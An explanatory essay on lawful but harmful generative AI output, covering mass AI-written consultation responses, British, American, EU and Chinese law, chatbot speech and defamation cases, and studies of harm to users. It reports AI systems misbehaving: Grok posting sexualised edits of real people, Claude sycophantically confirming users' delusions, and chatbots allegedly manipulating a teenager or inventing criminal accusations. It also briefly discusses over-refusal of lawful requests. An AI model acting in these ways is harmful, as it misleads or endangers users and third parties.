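# Legal but Harmful AI Outputs: Acceptable-Use Policies, Misuse Monitoring, Disclosure and Provenance

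## What counts as a legal but harmful output

A legal but harmful output is any text, image, audio or video from a generative AI system that harms a person or society but breaks no law where someone makes and uses it. Some harmful outputs, such as sexual images of children, are crimes almost everywhere, but far more are lawful, including covert propaganda, tips that worsen an eating disorder, and floods of worthless text. Legislators leave most of this lawful material alone, so the companies that build and run the systems decide what to forbid, how to detect it and what to tell the public.

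Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 500 letters opposing a wind farm, each worded differently and signed by a citizen who does not exist. Any one letter might make a fair point about noise or about lorries on a narrow road. A real resident could have written it, and sending it may well be legal. But an official who opens all 500 will wrongly think that 500 people object.

Planning officials already face something close to this. In January 2026 the Scottish Government's Energy Consents Unit, which handles applications for wind farms and pylon lines, stopped taking public responses by email. Officials had complained internally about a rise in AI-written submissions from unverified senders, according to The Ferret's *AI flooded the Scottish Government with wind farm objections*. ObjectNow, a volunteer-run service that helps people draft objections with AI, told The Ferret it checks that every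 letter comes from a real person with real concerns, and accused the unit of muting opposition. If ObjectNow is right about its checks, its users deceived nobody, and only the volume of letters burdened officials.

A regional air regulator in southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. The regulator contacted about 175 of the listed senders, and three of the five who replied said they had sent no comment, Planning Magazine reported. Five replies are too few to estimate how common this was, and the agency never firmly concluded that AI had written the comments.

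### Lawful where, harmful to whom

An output belongs in this category if it is lawful and does harm. Both tests can only be applied to an output in a particular setting.

Lawfulness depends on the place, the people and sometimes the procedure. The wind farm letters could have been a crime if they had been about a London nightclub's licence. When Westminster City Council reviewed the licence of Heaven, a well-known LGBT club, it received many emails of complaint, apparently from neighbours. The club's barrister, Kolvin, wrote in *False statements in licensing proceedings* that the emails were variants of one another and that AI had plainly composed them. The council also received a petition with over 2,000 signatures, 144 of them from people called Ryan. In April 2026 a local businessman admitted a criminal offence over two of the emails, according to 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub*, a note from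 Kolvin's chambers. The offence, in section 158 of the Licensing Act 2003, covers false statements in licensing proceedings, and Kolvin describes this as the first conviction for it. A wind farm application is not a licensing proceeding, so the same conduct there would be a crime only under some other law. Britain does have a general offence of sending knowingly false messages, but prosecutors must show that the sender meant to cause the recipient non-trivial psychological or physical harm, and wasting a planning officer's time is unlikely to qualify.

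A legal output can harm the reader, as when someone with an eating disorder gets advice on fasting. It can harm a third party who never used the system. It can also harm something many people share, such as a public consultation. This last kind of harm is the hardest to see in a single output, because one false letter among hundreds changes almost nothing. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a policy research group, finds no universal definition of harmful content and little agreement on when harm justifies intervention, in *Addressing “Lawful but Awful” Content* (2026). Whoever applies the harm test therefore has a good deal of discretion, and much of the dispute over private companies' rules is about that discretion.

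Illegal output falls outside the category, however harmful, because a provider has no real choice about forbidding it. Output that merely offends also falls outside. A crude joke about a religion may upset believers, but it doesn't count as harmful unless it does something further, such as driving people out of a discussion. People disagree about where offence ends and harm begins. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) asked six chatbots for what they call "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial statements that may cause pain to members of a community without amounting to incitement. Their prompts included requests for arguments that transgender women should be kept out of women's tournaments and that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. They treat refusals as excessive restriction, but a provider that counts the pain itself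 as harm would see them as its policy working as intended.

Honest errors are harder to classify because they can be both lawful and harmful. The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* warns that English councils now receive AI-written comments on planning applications that cite nonexistent policy or case law. Officials lose time over these comments. But both the resident and the company that supplied the chatbot wanted correct citations, so the remedy is a more accurate system, and a rule about permitted uses would add little. If the resident notices the invented case and submits the comment anyway, the honest error becomes misuse.

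### Satire, dieting and homework

The same words or pictures can be harmless with one user and harmful with another, and the two tests are hard to apply in such cases.

A generated video in which a prime minister sings an apology for a broken promise may be legal or illegal depending on the country and sometimes the date. *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (Keller, 2025) notes that California's legislature restricted election-related deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people), but that challenges under the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee of the US Constitution, have succeeded in lower courts. The video doesn't harm viewers who get the joke, and satire is meant to embarrass politicians. But if someone cuts the song, keeps the apology and posts the clip without a caption on the eve of a vote, some viewers will take it for a confession. The clip is then legal but harmful,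 or illegal where a deepfake law is in force. CNTI points out that automated systems often misread satire because they lack context, and that human review of everything is impossible at scale. A company looking at the prompt has even less context than a social media moderator, because the caption and the audience do not exist yet.

Whether weight-loss advice is harmful depends on who reads it. Advice on losing five kilos by summer is mostly useful to an adult, but the same paragraph may worsen the illness of a fourteen-year-old who already skips meals. The advice is lawful in both cases and meets the harm test only in the second. Age is a rough proxy, since many adults have eating disorders, and the provider often knows neither the user's age nor the user's health. It has to infer them from the conversation, ask, or write one answer that is tolerable for everyone.

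A student who asks an AI model for an essay on the causes of the First World War generally breaks no law. The essay harms no one if the student reads it as a model answer, but submitting it as their own work deceives the examiner and disadvantages classmates who wrote theirs. If the practice spreads, employers can infer less from a degree. The essay therefore becomes a legal but harmful output when the student submits it, after the AI company's part is over. A company that refused all essay requests would mostly turn away people with innocent reasons. The school is better placed to act because it set the task and knows its own rules.

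### "Legal but harmful" in Britain

The phrase "legal but harmful" comes from a British argument about social media. The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* of 2019 proposed a statutory duty of care, enforced by an independent regulator, that would require online companies to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe. The government sorted harms into three categories: those with a clear definition, mostly crimes such as revenge pornography; those with "a less clear definition", including disinformation, trolling, intimidation and the advocacy of self-harm; and children's exposure to material that is legal for adults. Companies would face stricter requirements for clearly illegal harms than for those that "may be legal but harmful, depending on the context". The list was deliberately neither exhaustive nor fixed, which suited a fast-changing field but alarmed people who wanted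 to know in advance what they could post.

The Online Safety Bill, which the UK government published in draft in 2021, would have required the largest platforms to assess and address certain content that was legal but harmful to adults. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Bill* called this the bill's most controversial and least understood part. The duties included transparency obligations but never required platforms to delete such material, as the news report *UK confirms removal of Online Safety Bill's 'legal but harmful' clause* pointed out.

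Opponents worried that platforms would take down lawful posts, because they risked a penalty for doing too little about them and none for doing too much. They also worried that a future government could use the bill to restrict speech. Nine senior Conservatives gave that warning in a July 2022 letter to the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content*. On 28 November 2022 a new minister, Michelle Donelan, dropped the adult duties. The UK Government's *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws* gave both worries as grounds, along with the complaint that the bill would create "a quasi-legal category of speech". Labour's Lucy Powell replied that the change would embolden abusers, Covid deniers and hoaxers, according to LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’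 Online Safety Bill*. Neither prediction about the adult duties was tested, because the duties never came into force.

In their place the UK Government offered a "triple shield". Platforms must remove illegal content and anything their own terms of service prohibit, and the largest must also give adults tools to avoid certain legal material, including posts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and posts that stir up hatred over race, religion, sex and similar traits. Children kept much stronger protection. Under the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, services must prevent children from seeing pornography and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The Act also made it a crime to encourage or assist serious self-harm, which moved such messages from legal but harmful to illegal.

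The part about terms of service is the most instructive for AI. A platform may write whatever terms it likes, but it must enforce them. If it bans harmful health disinformation, for example, and then fails to act on it, the regulator, Ofcom, can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover. Parliament gave up naming the lawful speech that companies should deal with for adults and left companies to decide what to forbid.

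### "Lawful but awful" in America

Americans more often speak of content that is "lawful but awful". The idea is older than the internet. CNTI gives the example of licensed Rwandan radio stations that legally called Tutsis "cockroaches" in the years before the 1994 genocide. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, uses the phrase for speech that most people find abhorrent but the First Amendment protects. One of her examples, in *What Online Content Are We Regulating*, is picketers near a soldier's funeral with signs reading "Thank God for IEDs". Keller argues that few users want to see the scams, pro-anorexia videos and racist screeds that platforms remove, but that an American legislature will generally lose in court if it tries to order such material off the internet.

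Keller's *Lawful but Awful*, a 2022 essay prompted by Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, proposes "middleware", competing services that sit between a platform and its users and filter content by rules each user picks. At a debate reported by Harvard Law School, Keller imagined people selecting "the Disney flavor of YouTube" or a version curated by their church. Jameel Jaffer of Columbia, who also spoke, agreed that courts should strike down most of the platform laws then before them. But he feared that the First Amendment would be read to make every regulation censorship, and he complained that the democratic public is not represented in these disputes.

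"Awful" and "harmful" mean different things. Nearly everyone finds the funeral signs awful, but it is arguable whether they do harm beyond the distress. The wind farm letters are each polite and would shock nobody, yet together they corrupt a public decision. Keller's remedy, a filter that spares readers what they would rather not see, suits material like the signs much better. The planning officer has to read the letters, and a teenager with an eating disorder may choose a filter that lets in the very material that harms them.

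### Generating content instead of hosting it

Both phrases developed around companies that host other people's content. As the UK Government summarised it in 2019, British law protected a platform from liability for illegal content that it hosted rather than created, unless the platform knew about the content and failed to act. The Online Safety Act likewise centres on the "user-to-user service", where one person's content reaches another, whereas a private chat with an AI system involves only one person.

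A chatbot's response has no human author to remove. A forum moderator can delete a post and suspend whoever wrote it, but a chatbot's user supplies only an instruction, which may be only one line, and the model writes the rest. The provider can suspend that user, but the model will write the same thing for the next one unless someone changes the model or filters its output. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, the UChicago Data Science Institute's account of research on 14 consumer AI tools, observes that the provider therefore has both the instruction and the response to judge, while a forum has only the post.

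Much AI output also never reaches the public. Unlike a social media post, a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama draw on the Rabat Plan of Action, an international standard with six factors for judging incitement to hatred. They conclude that one factor, how widely the speech spreads, is probably less worrying for chatbots than for social media. Yet they found that AI companies' hate speech rules were stricter than the platforms'. Their argument is good when the harm depends on an audience. It hardly applies to the teenager's diet plan, which can do harm even if nobody else sees it, or to the 500 letters, which were meant to be sent.

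Models seem less willing to write controversial content when it is meant for publication. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each, 512 in total, and found all but DeepSeek's more willing to set out the arguments for a position than to write social media content. The researchers suggest that the models are more sensitive to requests that look like advocacy, which is a plausible but speculative explanation.

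The biggest practical difference is timing. Social media companies mostly act after a post has gone up, whereas an AI provider can act before the content exists. Appel (2024) draws this contrast in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, which compares the two media feature by feature. Prevention is better than removal, but it is harder to notice. Someone whose post is deleted can see that it is gone and complain. But a model trained to avoid a subject will usually still answer, a little more vaguely, and the user may never learn that anything is missing. Because users expect an answer at once, providers rely heavily on automated moderation, and human reviewers take no part when the output is generated, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Contract or gig workers help train the automated systems beforehand and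 see a lot of disturbing material in the process.

### The path of a request

The user who wants the 500 letters might write them through a campaign website that runs on another company's model. The company that trained the model is the developer. The website's owner, who offers others a product built on that model, is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A request can go through up to eight points of control.

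1. Before anyone types anything, the deployer has agreed to the developer's acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that set out forbidden uses, and the user has agreed to the deployer's terms. Those documents settle whether inventing citizens counts as misuse, which means any use the provider's policy forbids, legal or not.
2. The user enters the request. The website adds instructions of its own, for instance to sign every letter with the account holder's name, and may screen the request or check that the account belongs to a real person. The developer, one step removed, usually cannot check that.
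3. The developer may run the prompt through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "violates the policy" and "does not". "Write 500 letters from invented residents" is easy to catch. "Write a letter from a retired teacher worried about turbine noise", sent 500 times with small changes, is not.
4. The model writes the letter or declines to, which is a refusal. Its training largely decides which.
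5. A classifier may check the finished text before the user sees it. The developer can also build in a watermark, a signal that software can later recognise, or attach a provenance record of where the content came from.
6. The website shows the letter and, if it practises disclosure, tells the user that AI wrote it. The user knew that already. The planning officer is the one who needs telling, and a notice on the website will not reach the council.
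7. Misuse monitoring looks back over the records of many requests, partly by software and partly by human investigators. Hundreds of near-identical letters from one account in an afternoon stand out here, though each looked innocent on its own.
8. The user sends the letters, or posts them. From then on the recipient's rules apply, such as the Scottish unit's insistence on its own portal, or a social media platform's labelling policy. How platforms make and apply rules for AI-generated content is poorly understood, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), because earlier research concentrated on how well they moderate harmful deepfakes.

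A user can avoid the developer's screening and monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machine. The developer then sees no prompts and keeps no records. The model may still refuse, but if the user retrains it to stop refusing, the only checks left are the ones the council makes when it receives the letters.

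## Where the law stops, and how the line moves

Few laws apply to those 500 letters themselves, so most of the checks on them are left to companies or the council. Courts punish words mainly when they fall into a few long-established categories, such as threats, fraud and defamation. Each category has conditions, such as an identifiable victim, provable intent or measurable loss. An invented resident's opinion about turbine noise usually meets none of them. Fasting advice is also hard to fit into these categories, because it is hard to prove that a particular paragraph made a particular reader ill.

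In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the law can forbid. Government generally can't restrict speech because of its content unless the speech belongs to an unprotected category or the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received a military medal, because falsity alone does not remove a statement's constitutional protection. A state that wanted to outlaw invented residents would therefore have to show that they do some harm beyond being false, though the First Amendment does not stop a private company from forbidding them.

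### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Nobody knows yet how far this protection covers AI output. The Supreme Court has a test for whether conduct, such as displaying an altered flag, counts as expression. The speaker must intend a particular message, and the audience must be likely to understand it (Giovana Lopes and Marco Bassini, *Artificial Constitutionalism?*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). Opponents of protection say a language model does not meet the first requirement. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a court brief that a model produces text by statistical methods and has no human intent or expressive purpose.

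The usual reply is that the test applies to conduct, not speech. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, called its chatbots' output "pure speech" and quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers". Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank, also holds in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech and not conduct. That seems correct for words on a screen, but it leaves open whose First Amendment right is at stake.

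The expression in a chatbot's output could be the developer's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues this in *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025), pointing to the people who rate a model's answers during training. If a company tells them to reward answers that accept the scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it, it has made an expressive choice. This argument works well for a stance the company deliberately trained into the model, but is much weaker for a sentence that nobody there foresaw.

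The right could also be the user's. Whoever orders the 500 letters has a message, and the model only supplies the wording.

Finally, it could belong to the person who reads the answer. American courts recognise a right to receive information, and EFF argues that this right holds even when the speaker has no free speech rights. The nearest precedent may be Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology drew that comparison in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

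If AI output is not speech, Branum warned, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. If it is speech, most laws aimed at its content must meet the demanding test above. Damages claims also become harder, because American courts treat an award of damages for speech as a restriction by the state. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution told Bloomberg Government that a jury should not get to decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide too favourably.

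But speech can still be illegal. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, noted in the same article that incitement and threats are speech too, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. EFF accepts regulation that is tailored to the harm. Treating AI output as speech would therefore make regulation harder but still possible. Courts have a strong reason to hesitate before treating it as something else, because that could remove the constitutional limit on regulation altogether.

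### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American case followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots told him they loved him, that some conversations became sexual, and that he grew dependent on the chatbots and withdrew from other people. She also alleged, among other things, that the app was psychologically manipulative and failed to check users' ages.

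The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots write. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman sees a tactical advantage in this argument because a company that relies on its users' rights need not admit to being a publisher, which could hurt it in a defamation case. Goldman thinks the ruling was wrong but was uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener had allegedly become addicted and harmed himself.

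On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media. Conway read it as distinguishing an algorithm that carries out a platform's decision to remove certain views, which expresses the platform's choice, from a model that works autonomously, which may not express anyone's choice.

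Conway also wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. The wording closely follows a 1980s appeal ruling about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners argued that free speech exempted them from buying a business licence. Garcia's lawyers had cited the case. Goldman calls the footnote a straw man, because the defendants were companies, which do have First Amendment rights, and nobody had sued the chatbot.

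The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin, explains that the judge had only declined to decide the free speech question so early in the case. Her handling of product liability, the law of defective goods, may matter more for later lawsuits. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman calls that distinction illusory because one can't discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, since government may not require them online. A month later the Supreme Court weakened that argument by upholding a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites.

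The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, asked for an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It objected to Conway's reliance on Barrett's opinion, which is not binding law. It also warned against delay, arguing that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades and that people would censor themselves while the question stayed open. Conway refused permission to appeal in July 2025, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026).

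No higher court reviewed her ruling. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive answer by July 2026. The best-known American ruling on AI speech therefore comes from a trial judge who declined to decide the question, and it does not bind other courts.

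The question has since come up in lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

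### Defamation and the sceptical reader

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, whatever tool produced them, but a false and damaging accusation from a chatbot may still be lawful. When the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms, it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

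*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons the court gave for ruling against Walters. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show damages the law would compensate. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings and had decided that the story was false. Walters also argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports the court's answer that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however careful it had been.

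Those facts also matter in a second case. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made in 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Judge Adams (2026) let the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, proceed in Delaware in July 2026. Google had cited Walters and its own warnings that the tools make mistakes. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, whereas a complaint in Delaware need only describe something possible. Starbuck also says he complained to Google's lawyers before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he proves that, Google will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

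Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced output saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and he cites that output as evidence. Google objected that he could not accuse the system of producing falsehoods and then rely on what it said, but Adams allowed the claim to stand for now. The ruling does not establish that AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that point for the purposes of its motion.

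Walters might also have lost under English law. Tedone notes that a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. She doubts that warnings will keep protecting companies as readers come to trust AI more.

### Europe and China

Lopes and Bassini observe that European courts weigh free expression against other rights rather than putting it first, which leaves legislators more room to regulate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include illegal content, but also harm to elections, public health, the protection of minors and people's mental well-being, which lawful material can cause too. The European Commission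 can fine companies that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require anyone to delete lawful posts, and neither did the duties concerning adults that Britain dropped from its own bill.

The Act was written for platforms. A chatbot built into a large social network falls within that network's risk assessment, but the provider of a stand-alone chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine.

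Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. A companion app built to frighten lonely users out of cancelling might be banned if the harm were serious enough. A general-purpose model that writes a deceptive letter on request probably would not be, because it is the user who deceives the recipient.

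In China, the government itself decides much more of what AI systems may produce. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid obscenity, false and harmful information, and content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. For example, a chatbot offered to the public in China must not write a student's essay in favour of Taiwanese independence, which would be ordinary homework in Britain.

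### Sexual deepfakes of adults

The law also varies within a country. A few years ago, an American who made a fake nude of an adult colleague might have broken the law in one state but not in another. Most states had laws on intimate images, but they differed on whether a fabricated picture counted, what the maker had to intend, and whether the victim could sue.

Congress set a national minimum with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake made with AI. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

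The Act left two gaps. It punishes publishing, so a person who makes a fake of an adult without publishing it commits no crime under the Act. It also defines "intimate" as essentially nudity or sexual conduct, so it usually doesn't cover a fake of a colleague in a bikini.

The second gap became very visible around the start of 2026. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Some of the pictures showed children, which raised issues under the separate and much stricter law on child abuse images. Many of the pictures of adults humiliated the women in them but were hard to bring under the federal Act.

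Regulators responded with the powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general opened another. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. X first limited image generation to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. In February, Britain brought into force an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, so the law now applies when an image is generated, not only when it is published.

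Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis have no sympathy for such apps or for Grok, but they object to how the law is drafted. The post on Minnesota calls it far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". A law that bans a tool has to define it without covering ordinary image editing, whereas a law against publishing fake nudes targets a specific harm to a specific person.

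### Election deepfakes

American courts, by contrast, have loosened the legal limits on election deepfakes. California passed two laws in September 2024, after a video imitating Kamala Harris's voice spread on X. One restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around an election, and the other required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made the video and called it a parody, sued within hours.

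A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law that October and struck down both in August 2025. He ruled against the platform law because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. He found that the distribution law violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive ways to deal with deception, including rebutting it. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii, in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

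The two kinds of deepfake can be made with the same software, but the law treats them differently because they cause different harms and differ in their value as speech. A fake nude injures one identifiable person and contributes nothing to public debate. A fake speech by a candidate injures voters in general, but parody of politicians is among the speech that American courts protect most strongly. The reasoning in California does not automatically defeat every election law, since a narrower statute on false polling dates, for example, would target a more definite harm. But a prime minister's sung apology would now be difficult to outlaw in California, even without the song and caption.

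### Companion chatbots

Legislators have had more success with laws that specify what a company must do when a conversation becomes dangerous. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's law, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for preventing suicidal content and steps to limit sexually explicit material shown to minors, and it lets injured users sue. Both laws include duties to tell users they are talking to a machine.

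These laws still regulate what a chatbot writes, but they tie the duty to a specific danger, which is close to the tailoring that EFF says the First Amendment requires. They also leave many decisions to the company, because a statute can't specify how a model should answer every distressed teenager. A written protocol doesn't help if the software fails to detect the warning signs.

Other officials want broader liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what Rinkerman describes as the first such suit by a state. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a much blunter measure than either state's law.

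### One product, many laws

A company that offers the same chatbot in Orlando, Paris and Shanghai can't use "legal" as its rule, because the law differs in each place and may change by next year. Blocking outputs only where they are unlawful would have allowed Grok to produce many of the bikini pictures in the United States. Applying the strictest law everywhere would subject users in Paris to China's limits on political speech.

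Courts can also strike down laws, and legislatures can pass new ones, during the months a company may spend training a model and the year or more it may keep that model in service. The company has to adjust to local law wherever it operates, but it also needs its own default policy for everything the law leaves open.

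## How lawful outputs cause harm, and how much

A company that writes its own default policy has to judge which lawful outputs do real damage. An output can hurt the user or change what people believe. Outputs that are harmless individually can also arrive in such quantity that readers can't cope. Researchers have run large experiments on persuasion, but their data on harm to users are mostly observational, and they have barely measured the effects of volume.

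Where the harm becomes visible also matters. Some harm is visible in a single output, some only in an account's history, and some only in the outside world, where the provider can't see it.

### Harm to the person in the conversation

The most careful experiment on emotional dependence comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

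The differences between the randomised groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot ended up less lonely than people who typed, but only by a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The benefits of voice faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign how long anyone used it, which averaged about five minutes a day and ranged from one minute to 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have turned to the chatbot as a result. There was also no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with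 other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial gives a provider good reason to monitor its heaviest users, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot made them lonelier.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, can also do harm, and it is dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they did the study. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. Usually the user suggested the falsehood, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were jointly watching them, Claude replied with words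 like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the reply. Some of these conversations ran to 50 or more exchanges.

In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. That is probably an undercount, because people who act on a delusion rarely come back to report it. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severely risky ones.

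Sharma and colleagues found that users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This weakens some evidence from Anthropic, which found that people's mood usually improves over a supportive conversation and took this to suggest that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. A person's mood may well also improve when a chatbot confirms their theory of persecution, so neither ratings nor mood can separate help from harm here.

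OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed figures on users in crisis. In a given week, an estimated 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week in each of the first two groups and 630,000 in the third, with some people in more than one group.

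These are counts of people who seem to be in trouble, and many of them would be in trouble even without ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that its software flags some conversations wrongly, and because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can distort the counts. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000 would account for a third of the 0.15%. Even if the true number is much smaller, there would be hundreds of thousands of people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous. Training seems to help. An October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% on a deliberately difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to OpenAI's automated grading.

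Evidence on eating disorders is much thinner, and OpenAI's crisis figures have no category for them. The company has since said it will alert parents with linked accounts when a teenager's conversation involves disordered eating. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, points out that outsiders don't know how often those alerts fail or how many teenagers avoid them by logging out or giving a false age. Anthropic says dangerous weight-loss advice is a typical reason for Claude to resist a request in a coaching or counselling conversation. Both companies take the danger seriously, but their safeguards don't show how many people get ill.

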